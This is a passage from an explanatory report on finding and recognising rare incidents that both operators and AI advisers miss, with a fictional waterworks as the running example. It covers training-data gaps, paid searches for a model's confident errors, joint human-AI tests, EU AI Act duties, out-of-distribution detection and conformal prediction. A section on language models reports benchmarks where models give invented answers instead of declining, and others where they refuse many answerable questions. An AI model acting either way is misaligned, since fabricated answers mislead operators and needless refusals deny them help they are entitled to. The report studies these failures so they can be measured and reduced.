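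The system's design can supply further entries. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, draw a diagram of every point where the AI passes something to the person or the person to the AI. They ask how each could fail, then trace the causes and consequences. Their example is an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. It was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, a case near the AI's design limits produces a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. If this keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the AI or follow it without understanding. One remedy they suggest is to design for a margin beyond the expected conditions,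 though they say checking whether design limits are right is still an open research question.

### Counting on both sides

The next step is to count how often each condition appears in the AI's data and in the staff's casework. The table shows six invented conditions at the waterworks, which has eight operators. A condition counts as thin for the AI if the logs contain fewer than 20 episodes, and thin for the staff if fewer than four operators have dealt with it in the past three years.

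| Condition | Episodes in eleven years of logs | Operators with recent experience | Thin for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump trip | 220 | 8 of 8 | Neither |
| Late readings from a data link | 40 | 8 of 8 | Neither |
| Slow drift in a chlorine meter | 150 | 2 of 8 | Staff |
| Restart after the annual shutdown | 0 | 7 of 8 | AI |
| Toxic algal bloom | 1 | 0 of 8 | Both |
| Intake valve stuck in frost | 3 | 0 of 8 | Both |

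Joint errors are likely in the last two rows. In the two rows above, the person and the AI can make up for each other's gaps if everyone knows which of them to believe. The AI has no data on restarts because the works switches off logging during the shutdown, so operators should give its advice little weight that week. The AI does have data on the chlorine meter's drift, but if two operators work each shift and the rota is random, just over half of all shifts have nobody with recent experience of it. Those shifts depend on the AI.

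The AI's column should count separate episodes rather than readings, because a single twelve-day bloom produces 17,280 one-minute readings. The staff column should count recent experience, since skill fades, and it should list drills separately from real cases. Wrong labels can make the counts too low. A search of the logs for stuck valves would find nothing if the operators had blamed all three episodes on a faulty flow meter. Only someone who had already talked to the fitter would know which readings to look for, which is a good reason to do the interviews first.

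The threshold of 20 is a judgement. Twenty similar pump trips may be plenty, while 20 blooms of different species may not be enough. If a supplier refuses to open its training data, or if the system is a large language model, for which counting would be hopeless, the waterworks has to try the system on cases from its own records.

### Why single counts miss combinations

A table of single conditions would have missed the winter storm in the earlier example, because it combined problems that were each familiar. If late readings affected 40 of the 4,018 days in the logs and were unrelated to pump trips, only about two of the 220 pump trips would be expected on such days (220 × 40/4,018). If a filter is also out for cleaning one day in ten, the expected number of days with all three problems is 0.2.

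Pairs of conditions may occur together more often than calculated, since a storm can cut the power to a pump and disturb a radio link at the same time. Counting the pairs in the logs is therefore better than calculating their number. A realistic list has too many pairs to check them all, so it is sensible to choose those in which one condition changes the right response to the other. For example, late readings change the right response to a pump trip because they hide the effect of the restart.

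Familiar weather conditions can combine in an unfamiliar way, as they did before a storm in Dubai in April 2024. The storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 km square, when the highest figure in the previous four decades of data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the northward wind and the humidity beforehand were each unusually high for Dubai, but not unprecedented. The region's record had no earlier case of the two together, and they carried more moisture north than at any other time in that record. The researchers note that checking for unusual combinations is hard in systems with many variables.

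One reason to test is that no table will contain the fire retardant. Another is that the table shows only where knowledge is scarce, and scarce data don't always lead to errors.

### Withholding a class from training

To find out how a model performs on an unseen kind of event, developers can remove every example of one kind from the training data, retrain the model, and test it on the removed examples or on later examples of that kind.

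Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data with strong storms removed. (A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the record.) The full training set covered the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. From one copy, the researchers removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. It also removed a quarter of the data, which might have weakened the model by itself, so they made a control set of the same size by deleting other moments at random and keeping the strong storms. A third set left out strong storms only in the western Pacific, and a fourth only in the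 North Atlantic.

They trained five models on each of the five sets and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023. The models trained on the full set and on the control set forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well, though they slightly underestimated it. The models trained without strong cyclones did worse. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the strengthening they predicted slowed sharply near 988 hectopascals, the limit of their training data. When the storm was already strong at the start of the forecast, they predicted that it would weaken.

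For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all of these models' forecasts stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days, while Category 5 in these data means below 970. A forecaster would have seen a moderate Category 3 storm on the screen, with nothing to suggest that the forecast was unreliable. The same models did about as well as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so the usual scores would not have revealed the gap.

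Models trained without strong tropical storms from just one ocean did much better on such storms there than models trained without any, apparently because they had learned from similar storms in the other ocean. Similarity seems to depend on how an event works rather than how extreme its numbers are. The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but a different mechanism drives those storms, and they did not help.

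The Dubai storm fits this pattern. Two newer AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm of rain five days ahead, although their data for the region contained nothing close to that amount. A third, FuXi, predicted the storm but forecast less than 33 mm. The 2026 study attributes the successes to comparable or stronger storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. The study did not include retraining the models without those storms, so this explanation is less certain than the cyclone result. For the waterworks, the explanation suggests that bloom records from another works may fill the gap, if its river and treatment process behave similarly.

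Withholding a class works as a test only if there are enough examples to remove and test on, and the waterworks has only one example of a bloom. It also takes a lot of computing. Each of the 25 weather models took about a week on four high-end processors. The model tested is a substitute, because the one in use has seen the class. Developers learn how that type of model behaves on something new, including whether it fails without warning. Sun and colleagues expected other AI weather models to have the same weakness but had tested only one model and one type of extreme.

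Developers can also withhold a combination of conditions from the training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a system that generates artificial storms. Its developers excluded from the training data all 96 storm records with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. The waterworks could likewise withhold records of pump trips on days when readings arrived late.

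These methods don't involve the staff, but a rough equivalent for people is easy to arrange. Operators who have never handled a condition can work through a past case of it without the manual page, and their answers show how well they can handle it with general knowledge alone.

### Invented incidents

When there is no past case to use, people can simulate or write one. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real hurricane and look for the smallest change to its starting weather that would lead to disaster. They score how closely a simulated storm matches the outcome they want, calculate how each part of the starting weather affects that score, adjust the starting weather slightly, and repeat. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. After small changes to its starting conditions, the simulated storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US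 East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They found similar solutions for four other hurricanes.

This produces incidents that are plausible because they are close to something that happened. But a simulator contains only the mechanisms its builders gave it or that it learned from data. If the plant simulator has no equation for how a fire retardant reacts with treatment chemicals, it will never show a failing process producing clear water. A learned simulator trained on the same logs as the AI under test is worse, because the two will tend to have the same gaps. For cyclones, Sun and colleagues thought physics-based models were a more promising source of artificial storms than generative AI.

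Experts can write scenarios that no simulator would produce. For example, a chemist from another waterworks could prepare two hours of meter readings for a contaminated river, and the operators and the AI could work through them as if they were live. However, the writer knows the answer and tends to put the most revealing reading where someone will notice it. Pasting the incident into an ordinary day's log, including its false alarms, makes the exercise harder and more realistic.

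Written scenarios can even be useful for unusual incidents. The writer can invent a substance that makes the meters give misleading readings, without having to guess the real chemical, and watch whether anyone starts to doubt the meters. This tests how the operators and the AI respond to an incident they don't understand. The results may carry over to the real retardant, whereas those from a drill on one particular chemical probably wouldn't. A good result wouldn't show how often such incidents occur or what the next one will be.

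### Paying people to find confident errors

In decision support, a model's worst errors are the confident ones, because they give the person no reason to look again. Checking cases at random is a poor way to find them. If the model was at least 99% confident on 10,000 past cases and wrong on 20 of them, a random sample of 300 would contain 0.6 errors on average, and more often than not it would contain none.

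An organisation can instead pay people to find cases the model gets wrong. They submit cases to the model and earn money for each error, with larger payments when the model was more confident. This gives them a reason to think about what the model might have failed to learn. The scheme needs a bonus for new kinds of error, or one person will find a weakness and submit many versions of it. It also needs a check on realism, or people will submit readings that no plant could produce. Someone other than the person who submitted the case has to establish the right answer.

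The results can't be used to estimate an error rate. If searchers find 40 confident errors in 500 attempts, the 8% measures how good they are at searching.

This method is less suited to finding joint errors, because searchers must know or suspect that the model is wrong to claim the payment. It therefore favours cases that at least one person understands. If the works' own operators do the searching, they will mostly find errors they would have caught anyway. It makes more sense to pay outsiders, such as a river ecologist or staff from other works, and then give the cases they find to the operators without saying that anything is wrong. The errors that the operators also miss are joint errors.

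Developers will reasonably want to correct the errors the searchers find. Once they do, the count of known errors falls to zero, but the unknown ones remain, and the search has to start again with the new version.

### Why random test sets flatter the system

The standard way to test a model is to shuffle the available cases, train on most of them and test on the rest, so the test cases resemble the training cases. In plant logs the resemblance can be very close. If developers shuffle the readings from the one bloom and keep a fifth for testing, about 96% of the test readings will have a neighbour in the training set from one minute before or after. The model will score very well on blooms because it has already seen that one. If developers instead keep each episode whole, the bloom goes into either the training set or the test set, and they can see that one bloom is not enough for both.

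Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, objected that most experiments on people and AI had split their data into training and test sets at random, and so had tested the AI at its best. They added test sets that differed from the training data. To predict whether defendants would break the terms of release before trial, they trained a model on defendants aged 25 or over and tested it on both that age group and younger defendants. They did much the same with a second set of criminal records. For a third task, they trained a model to recognise professions from longer biographies and tested it on both long and short ones.

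On the unfamiliar cases, the AI's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points for defendants and seven for biographies. The researchers had picked the splits that produced the largest gap, so these figures show that a shift can matter but are little help in estimating its usual effect. The models were also simple by current standards, and the people were online workers with no legal training.

The results for people are mildly encouraging. On familiar cases, people with AI advice tended to do worse than the AI alone. On unfamiliar defendants, they occasionally did slightly better than the AI and followed its wrong predictions less often. With biographies, however, people agreed with the AI more on unfamiliar cases. Testing on a random split can therefore overstate the AI's contribution and understate the person's, but people can't be relied on to become more sceptical of the AI when cases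 are unfamiliar to it.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested recent AI weather models on 178 tropical cyclones. For storms from 2025, one model, FGN, predicted location better than Europe's leading physics-based system in about 90% of the cases that could be scored. However, FGN still tended to forecast peak winds that were too weak, and the physics-based system's wind forecasts were more accurate.

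Average scores hid much of this because cyclones take up only about 0.5% of the points in a global simulation. Two of the AI models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, had nearly the same global score, yet GenCast was clearly better in the regions around cyclones. The regional score, in turn, hid that GenCast underestimated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did in the first days of a forecast. An assessor therefore has to ask for results on the quantity that causes the damage, such as peak wind.

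Better data can close this kind of gap. *TCBench* (2026), another cyclone benchmark, found that most global models, both AI and physics-based, had little or no ability to forecast rapid strengthening, and that models trained specifically for extremes did much better. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, whose developers added a dedicated cyclone database to the usual weather data. Its intensity forecasts beat those of specialised regional models. The developers could do this because meteorologists had kept cyclone records for decades, but similar records for the frost-bound valve would first have to be collected.

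### Testing people with good and bad advice

All of these tests can be run on the AI alone, but then they don't show how its errors affect the person using it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers varied the quality of the AI's advice to measure this effect. 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each judged ten intensive care patients. They all saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's percentage estimate of the chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, AI notes that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither. They rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, and performed well if they gave high ratings to the patients who had an emergency and low ratings to the others.

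*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53–67% better than without AI when its predictions were at their best, and 96–120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. These percentages measure how well people separated emergencies from other patients, so a fall can exceed 100%. If people working without AI rate emergencies four points higher than other patients, a fall of 100% means that with AI they rate both the same, and a fall of 120% means that they are more worried about the patients who are fine.

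Separate tests of the nurses and the AI would not have revealed that misleading predictions led nurses to get easy cases wrong. The results would have looked reassuring, because neither was better on every case and the algorithm struggled with some that nurses found easy, as one hopes for in a team. The notes did not prevent the nurses' errors, even where the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. According to the researchers, the participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, so more effort might not have helped.

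Most of the participants were students, and they rated concern on a screen instead of treating a patient who might have shown other signs. The percentages may therefore not apply to a ward with experienced staff, but the method does. The researchers call it Joint Activity Testing. Its main rule is to look separately at cases where the AI does well, where it is mediocre and where it fails, because an average would hide a few disasters among many small gains. They concede that the method requires expertise and is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on a data set. Most of their earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants.

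The waterworks could run a small version of this test on the rows of its table with little data or experience. For the stuck valve, some operators would get only the readings, some would also get correct advice, and others would get the AI's actual advice, which is wrong. Eight operators are too few for precise estimates, but if all three who see the wrong advice follow it, the waterworks has enough evidence to act. The test can't show how people behave when a wrong answer has consequences, or how they react to kinds of error it didn't include.

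### What an assessor should ask to see

Someone who assesses such an arrangement should ask for documents that exist only if the organisation has done the work:

- the list of conditions, with its sources and the names of the people interviewed
- the counts for the AI and for the staff, including the pairs of conditions that experts think interact
- test results for each condition as numbers of cases, with a description of how the developers separated test cases from training cases
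- results for the organisation's own staff working with the AI, including cases where its advice was wrong
- the decision taken on each condition that is thin for both, and the model version to which all of this applies

If no row in the table shows both little data and little human experience, that is more likely because the list of incidents is incomplete than because the plant is safe. It also helps to ask a night-shift operator separately what the table is missing.

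General checklists require less. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, includes yes-or-no checks on whether a system's error rates and limits are documented and whether tests under difficult conditions are complete. A supplier could answer yes to both after reporting one average error rate and testing the system on blurred images. The assessor still has to ask which conditions were difficult and for whom.

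### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will make part of this compulsory for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 10, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, providers, who develop or sell a system, must identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. Their data must be sufficiently representative and take account of the setting where people will use the system. These duties come close to requiring the AI's half of the coverage table, but they do not cover the staff's half.

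*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text, covers accuracy and robustness. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people. Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to do this. The article requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figures, and it leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

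*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers who control the input data must also make sure it is sufficiently representative, as the Austrian regulator RTR's *Deployer obligations* explains.

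For joint errors, the weak point in Article 14 is the role it gives the person. Oversight is meant to address, in particular, risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists as including risk management, data governance and robustness. The overseer is therefore a last defence against the AI's remaining errors. However, an operator could have every ability that Article 14 names and still know nothing about the retardant. Article 14 also does not require anyone to test people and the AI together, an omission that the Ohio State researchers criticise.

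None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water. But according to the amending regulation, a system meant solely to optimise performance or assist users is not a safety component, so whether a system is covered depends largely on the purpose its provider states. An AI adviser sold as a way to save chemicals might fall outside the rules, even if operators come to rely on it for safety.

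The duties apply to systems already in use before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A private waterworks that installs a system now and does not significantly change its design may never be covered, so it should write the tests it wants into the purchase contract.

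## How to recognise an unfamiliar incident as it happens

No test before use could have included the fire retardant, because nobody at the waterworks had thought of it. When it reaches the intake, the operators have to use the AI system's output, their own reactions and plant measurements to notice that something is wrong. Each of these can fail on the incidents that matter most, and operators soon ignore a warning that comes too often.

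### Warning signals from the AI system

The simplest signal is low confidence. A classifier gives each possible cause a raw score *z*, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of cause *k* = e^(*z* of cause *k*) / sum of e^(*z*) over all causes.

Scores of 4 for a settled river, 2 for a faulty meter and 1 for a change in pump speed become probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The highest probability is the system's confidence, and a warning appears when it falls below a threshold. But the probabilities add up to 100% over the causes the developers listed, so a cause missing from the list is given no probability. When the retardant makes the water look clear, the system can assign nearly all of the probability to the settled river.

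Disagreement among several models is another signal. Developers train the models on different random samples of the same data and calculate how much their predictions vary. If five models recommend 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41 milligrams of a chemical per litre, the standard deviation is 0.6. If they recommend 25, 33, 40, 49 and 58, it is 11.6, which suggests that there were too few data to determine the dose. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, treats disagreement as a rough sign of sparse data and warns that it is not a complete measure of abnormality. In the retardant case, all five models could agree on the wrong dose because they learned from logs in which clear water needed less treatment.

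Developers can also measure how far a case lies from the training data. The usual measure, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for the way measurements normally move together. For two measurements that are *a* and *b* standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ,

distance² = (*a*² − 2ρ*ab* + *b*²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose pump speed and flow have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the distance is 1.5. If speed is 1.5 standard deviations above average and flow is 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, although neither reading would set off an alarm by itself. Developers usually apply the formula to a network's internal features, which are the quantities it has learned to calculate from the raw readings.

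A related method trains a network to compress and rebuild familiar readings, and treats a large rebuilding error as a warning. According to *OOD-RL-Bench*, powerful networks can sometimes rebuild unfamiliar readings just as accurately.

### Why these signals miss unfamiliar cases

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that adjusting the formulas will not fix these detectors. Low confidence means a model does not clearly favour one of the labels it was trained on. A large distance means the model's internal features for a case are unusual. An entirely new case may produce neither. The researchers tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images through without a warning. On average, the confidence-based scores also let through more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

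Distance scores fail when a model has not learned the features that distinguish the new case from familiar ones. One network had been trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which did not require it to learn how cats differ from dogs. Given a dog image and a familiar image, its distance score would rate the dog as more unusual only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise reports that distance works well on inputs very different from the training data and less well on some that are closer to it.

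The obvious ways to improve detection of unfamiliar cases have had limited success. Li and colleagues added confidence and distance scores together, which improved detection only for some models and datasets. More training data can make disagreement between models less useful as a warning sign, because the models come to agree on unfamiliar cases too. A "something else" label works only for cases that resemble the examples used to teach it. One network learned to sort images into keyboards, porcupines and "something else", with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "something else". It then gave that label to bottles and cans, but not to hamsters and mice. Larger models trained on more varied images did better, although they improved slowly on unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones.

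A model can also be right about an unfamiliar case. It may read images from a new scanner well, and a warning about each one would waste time. When researchers trained a model to be unsure about unfamiliar images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

No single detector is best. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports that the ranking depends on the model and on how far the cases have moved from the training data. The waterworks should try a detector on its own records, for instance by building one on records that leave out the algal bloom and then running it on the bloom records. An alarm from a detector that passes this test is worth checking, but the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that an incident is familiar.

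### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that grows when the model is less certain. The waterworks would start with, say, 99 past incidents that have known causes and were not used to train the model. For each incident, it would calculate a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause. It would then take the 90th smallest score. If that is 0.85, every future set will contain all causes with a probability of at least 15%. The set would have one member for a plain pump trip where one cause has a probability of 93%, and three for an incident where the possible causes have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 18% and 12%.

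The set should contain the true cause at least 90% of the time. If the new incident comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that sets can contain the true cause less often than intended when the new case comes from a different distribution.

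An unfamiliar incident breaks the assumption by definition. No set of causes can include the retardant, because it is not on the model's list. The set may also be small, so if the model gives the settled river a probability of 95%, the operators see only that one reassuring answer.

The prediction sets can miss rare incidents even when the assumption holds, because the guarantee is an average over all cases. If ten incidents in 1,000 are algal blooms, the sets could miss all ten and still be right more than 90% of the time. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) confirms that the guarantee does not apply to each class separately, so it fails if some classes become more common. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) shows that the sets are right less often than guaranteed when harder groups of cases make up more of the total.

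In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic to test conformal prediction on eight business supply chain tasks, such as predicting payment terms. Lee trained models on data from before February 2020, then used data from the next few months to set thresholds so that each model's set of possible answers would contain the right one 90% of the time. On data from after July, the sets contained the right answer anywhere from 12% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. On the worst tasks, the models became more certain as they became less accurate.

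Standard tests for a change in the data flagged one on all eight tasks, but the size of the measured change had almost no relation to how much performance dropped. A model's dependence on its most important input predicted the drop better. In the three tasks with the largest drops, one input accounted for more than 47% of total importance, but this was also true of one task with a much smaller drop. The relationship was strong for one common type of decision-tree model and weak for neural networks, so it is not a general rule. It does suggest asking how a dosing model's advice would change if its most important meter gave misleading readings.

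### Whether language models decline to answer

A language model can say that it does not know. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. Some questions left out a necessary fact, such as one that asked how much of a drug to give a dog without stating its weight. The models correctly declined to answer almost every time on one dataset, but almost never on a medical one. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the versions without it. Lack of awareness may not be the whole problem, since *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs inside reasoning models that they had registered a problem as unsolvable before answering it anyway.

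Those models are now old, and the best current ones decline to answer far more reliably. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, looks at the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The lowest rate in its first results (2025) was 28%. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), two versions of Gemini 4 have a rate of about 4%, although the company changed the questions between the two tests.

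Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy in the current test, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67, but it is not the model that declines to answer most readily. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. A buyer who looks only at accuracy will not see how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining, which matters most for incidents outside every model's knowledge.

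A model can also decline to answer too often. In *Know2Guess* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. A newer model of similar size, Qwen3.5-9B, declined 92% of the questions it should have declined and only 6% of those it should have answered. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of all questions. An organisation should ask for the rates of both correct and needless refusals, because operators will stop consulting a system that keeps declining to answer.

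The wording of a question also affects how often a model invents an answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six mostly small models about concepts that do not exist. They invented an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what the concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. An operator who reads an unknown product name off a lorry should therefore ask whether the model has any information on the product before asking what it does to water.

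Part of the cause lies in training. Models usually earn a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess costs nothing. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave a reward *c*, between 0 and 1, for declining. In principle, it then pays to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds *c*. In practice, standard training often produced a model that always declined. They replaced the usual objective with

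(1 − *c*) × log Pr(right) + *c* × log Pr(not wrong),

which keeps up the pressure to solve problems even when the model has begun to decline nearly all of them. With *c* at 0.8, errors on a hard mathematics competition fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, and the share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These were small models working on mathematics, but the result suggests that developers can remove most wrong guesses at little cost.

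None of these tests quite matches the retardant case, because a question about a non-existent concept is plainly unanswerable, while a set of normal-looking meter readings seems to have an ordinary answer. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes separating questions that nobody could answer from those beyond a particular model. Knowing the reason helps people choose what to do next. If a fact is missing, they can make a telephone call or take a water sample, and if the model lacks the ability, they can use a better model or ask an expert.

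### What people notice

People often sense that something is wrong before they can say what it is. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) reviewed more than 1,000 accounts of incidents from nurses, firefighters, naval officers and others. In one, an experienced nurse walked past an incubator and noticed that the baby's colour was off. The baby's temperature had dropped over four readings, and a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. The nurse recognised a dangerous infection and fetched a doctor at once. A trainee caring for the same baby had thought the baby was sleepy, and had turned up the heat when its temperature fell.

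The trainee had taken the falling temperature to mean that the baby was cold, which explained that sign but not the others. Operators can guard against this mistake by keeping their explanations in one list. If they have blamed a meter, the weather and a slow valve within an hour, they should ask whether a single cause could explain all three signs.

People are surprised when they expected something else, and a trainee may have had no clear expectation. Surprise is therefore less useful for recognising unusual incidents, although people can still notice a departure from what is normal. For example, waterworks operators know that a river should be muddy in a wet week, so they can notice when it runs clear. *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) found that pilots had trouble revising their understanding after a surprise, partly because the cues were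 subtle. This makes it worth saying "that's odd" aloud, even if the person cannot explain why.

Another sign is an action that does not have the expected effect. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes 39 trainee anaesthetists in a simulated operating theatre. The patient's oxygen level was falling because mucus had partly blocked the breathing tube. Asthma and a collapsed lung were also plausible, but treating them brought no lasting improvement.

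| What the trainees did | Number | Solved the problem | Diagnoses considered | Treatment steps tried for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Stuck to one wrong diagnosis | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Jumped between diagnoses | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Worked through the steps | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

Repeated changes of diagnosis are an ambiguous sign, because the successful trainees considered almost as many diagnoses as those who jumped from one to another. The two groups differed more in how far they tested each diagnosis. Rudolph sorted the trainees after watching them, so the table cannot prove that testing caused the success. Changing diagnosis without a test in between is a better warning sign than the number of changes. The 11 trainees who stuck to one diagnosis show that keeping the same diagnosis doesn't mean it is right.

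People need to state what an action should achieve before they can notice that it has failed. Before restarting a pump, an operator could write "flow above 300 by 14:10". If the flow is still 240 then, either the restart did not work or the diagnosis is wrong. A firefighter quoted by Klein and colleagues used an imaginary egg timer in a similar way, giving a slow situation a little longer and withdrawing if it kept getting worse.

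### How well confidence tracks accuracy

People's stated confidence is least informative on difficult cases. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants were right 70% of the time on the case they found easiest and 35% on the hardest, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* found that confidence accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy on easy cases and 2% on difficult ones. Feedback improved the match between confidence and accuracy on easy cases but not on difficult ones.

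A likely reason, suggested in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, is that people need the same knowledge to judge a diagnosis as to make it. Someone who has never heard of a disease does not know that they have overlooked it. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* and found that clinicians' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy regardless of experience, although experienced clinicians seemed better at spotting complex cases.

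Asking people how hard a case was may be more useful than asking how sure they are. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, trainee doctors rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and more effortful. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a study of possible skin cancers on the face, found that accuracy was somewhat related to rated difficulty but not to confidence. The evidence is thin, since the first result came from an exploratory analysis and the second was a loose pattern, but the question is quick to ask.

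AI advice can make confidence even less informative. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists looked at mammograms a second time with AI output. They changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, mostly upwards, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. No group took a second look without the AI, so some of the increase in confidence may have come from looking twice.

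### Agreement between the person and the AI

When an operator and an AI agree on a familiar incident, they are probably right. If each is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they agree 90.5% of the time, and 99.7% of their shared answers are right. If each is right only 40% of the time on unfamiliar incidents and their errors are still independent, they agree 52% of the time, and 69% of their shared answers are wrong. The operator sees the same agreement on the screen in both cases.

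Correlated errors, like those Byun and Wilder found, make agreement more common but less informative, and people who overlook the correlation become too confident in that agreement. Disagreement is more useful because it gives people a reason to look again. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* describes radiologists who examined an AI's output more closely when it differed from their own reading.

Some organisations use a router, a program that sends each case to the person or the AI, whichever is more likely to be right. Like the perfect chooser described earlier, even the best router fails when both are wrong. It needs a third option, "neither", and a signal for when to choose it.

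### Checks that depend on neither

A useful check is independent of both the operator's judgement and the model's training. Physical limits are the easiest to use. A reservoir cannot empty faster than its outlets allow, and river water does not warm by ten degrees in a minute. If a reading breaks such a limit, either the instrument is wrong or something unexpected is happening.

Conservation laws can reveal problems when each reading looks normal. Water that enters a tank must leave it or raise the level. Suppose the meters show 300 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 280 flowing out. The stored volume should rise by 20 cubic metres an hour, but the level gauge shows it falling by 60. That leaves 80 cubic metres an hour unaccounted for. If the inflow, outflow and level figures are typically off by 6, 5.6 and 5 cubic metres an hour, and these errors are independent, their combined error is

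√(6² + 5.6² + 5²) = 9.6.

The gap is more than eight times as large, so it is almost certainly real. Water is escaping, a meter is wrong, or both, but the calculation does not show which.

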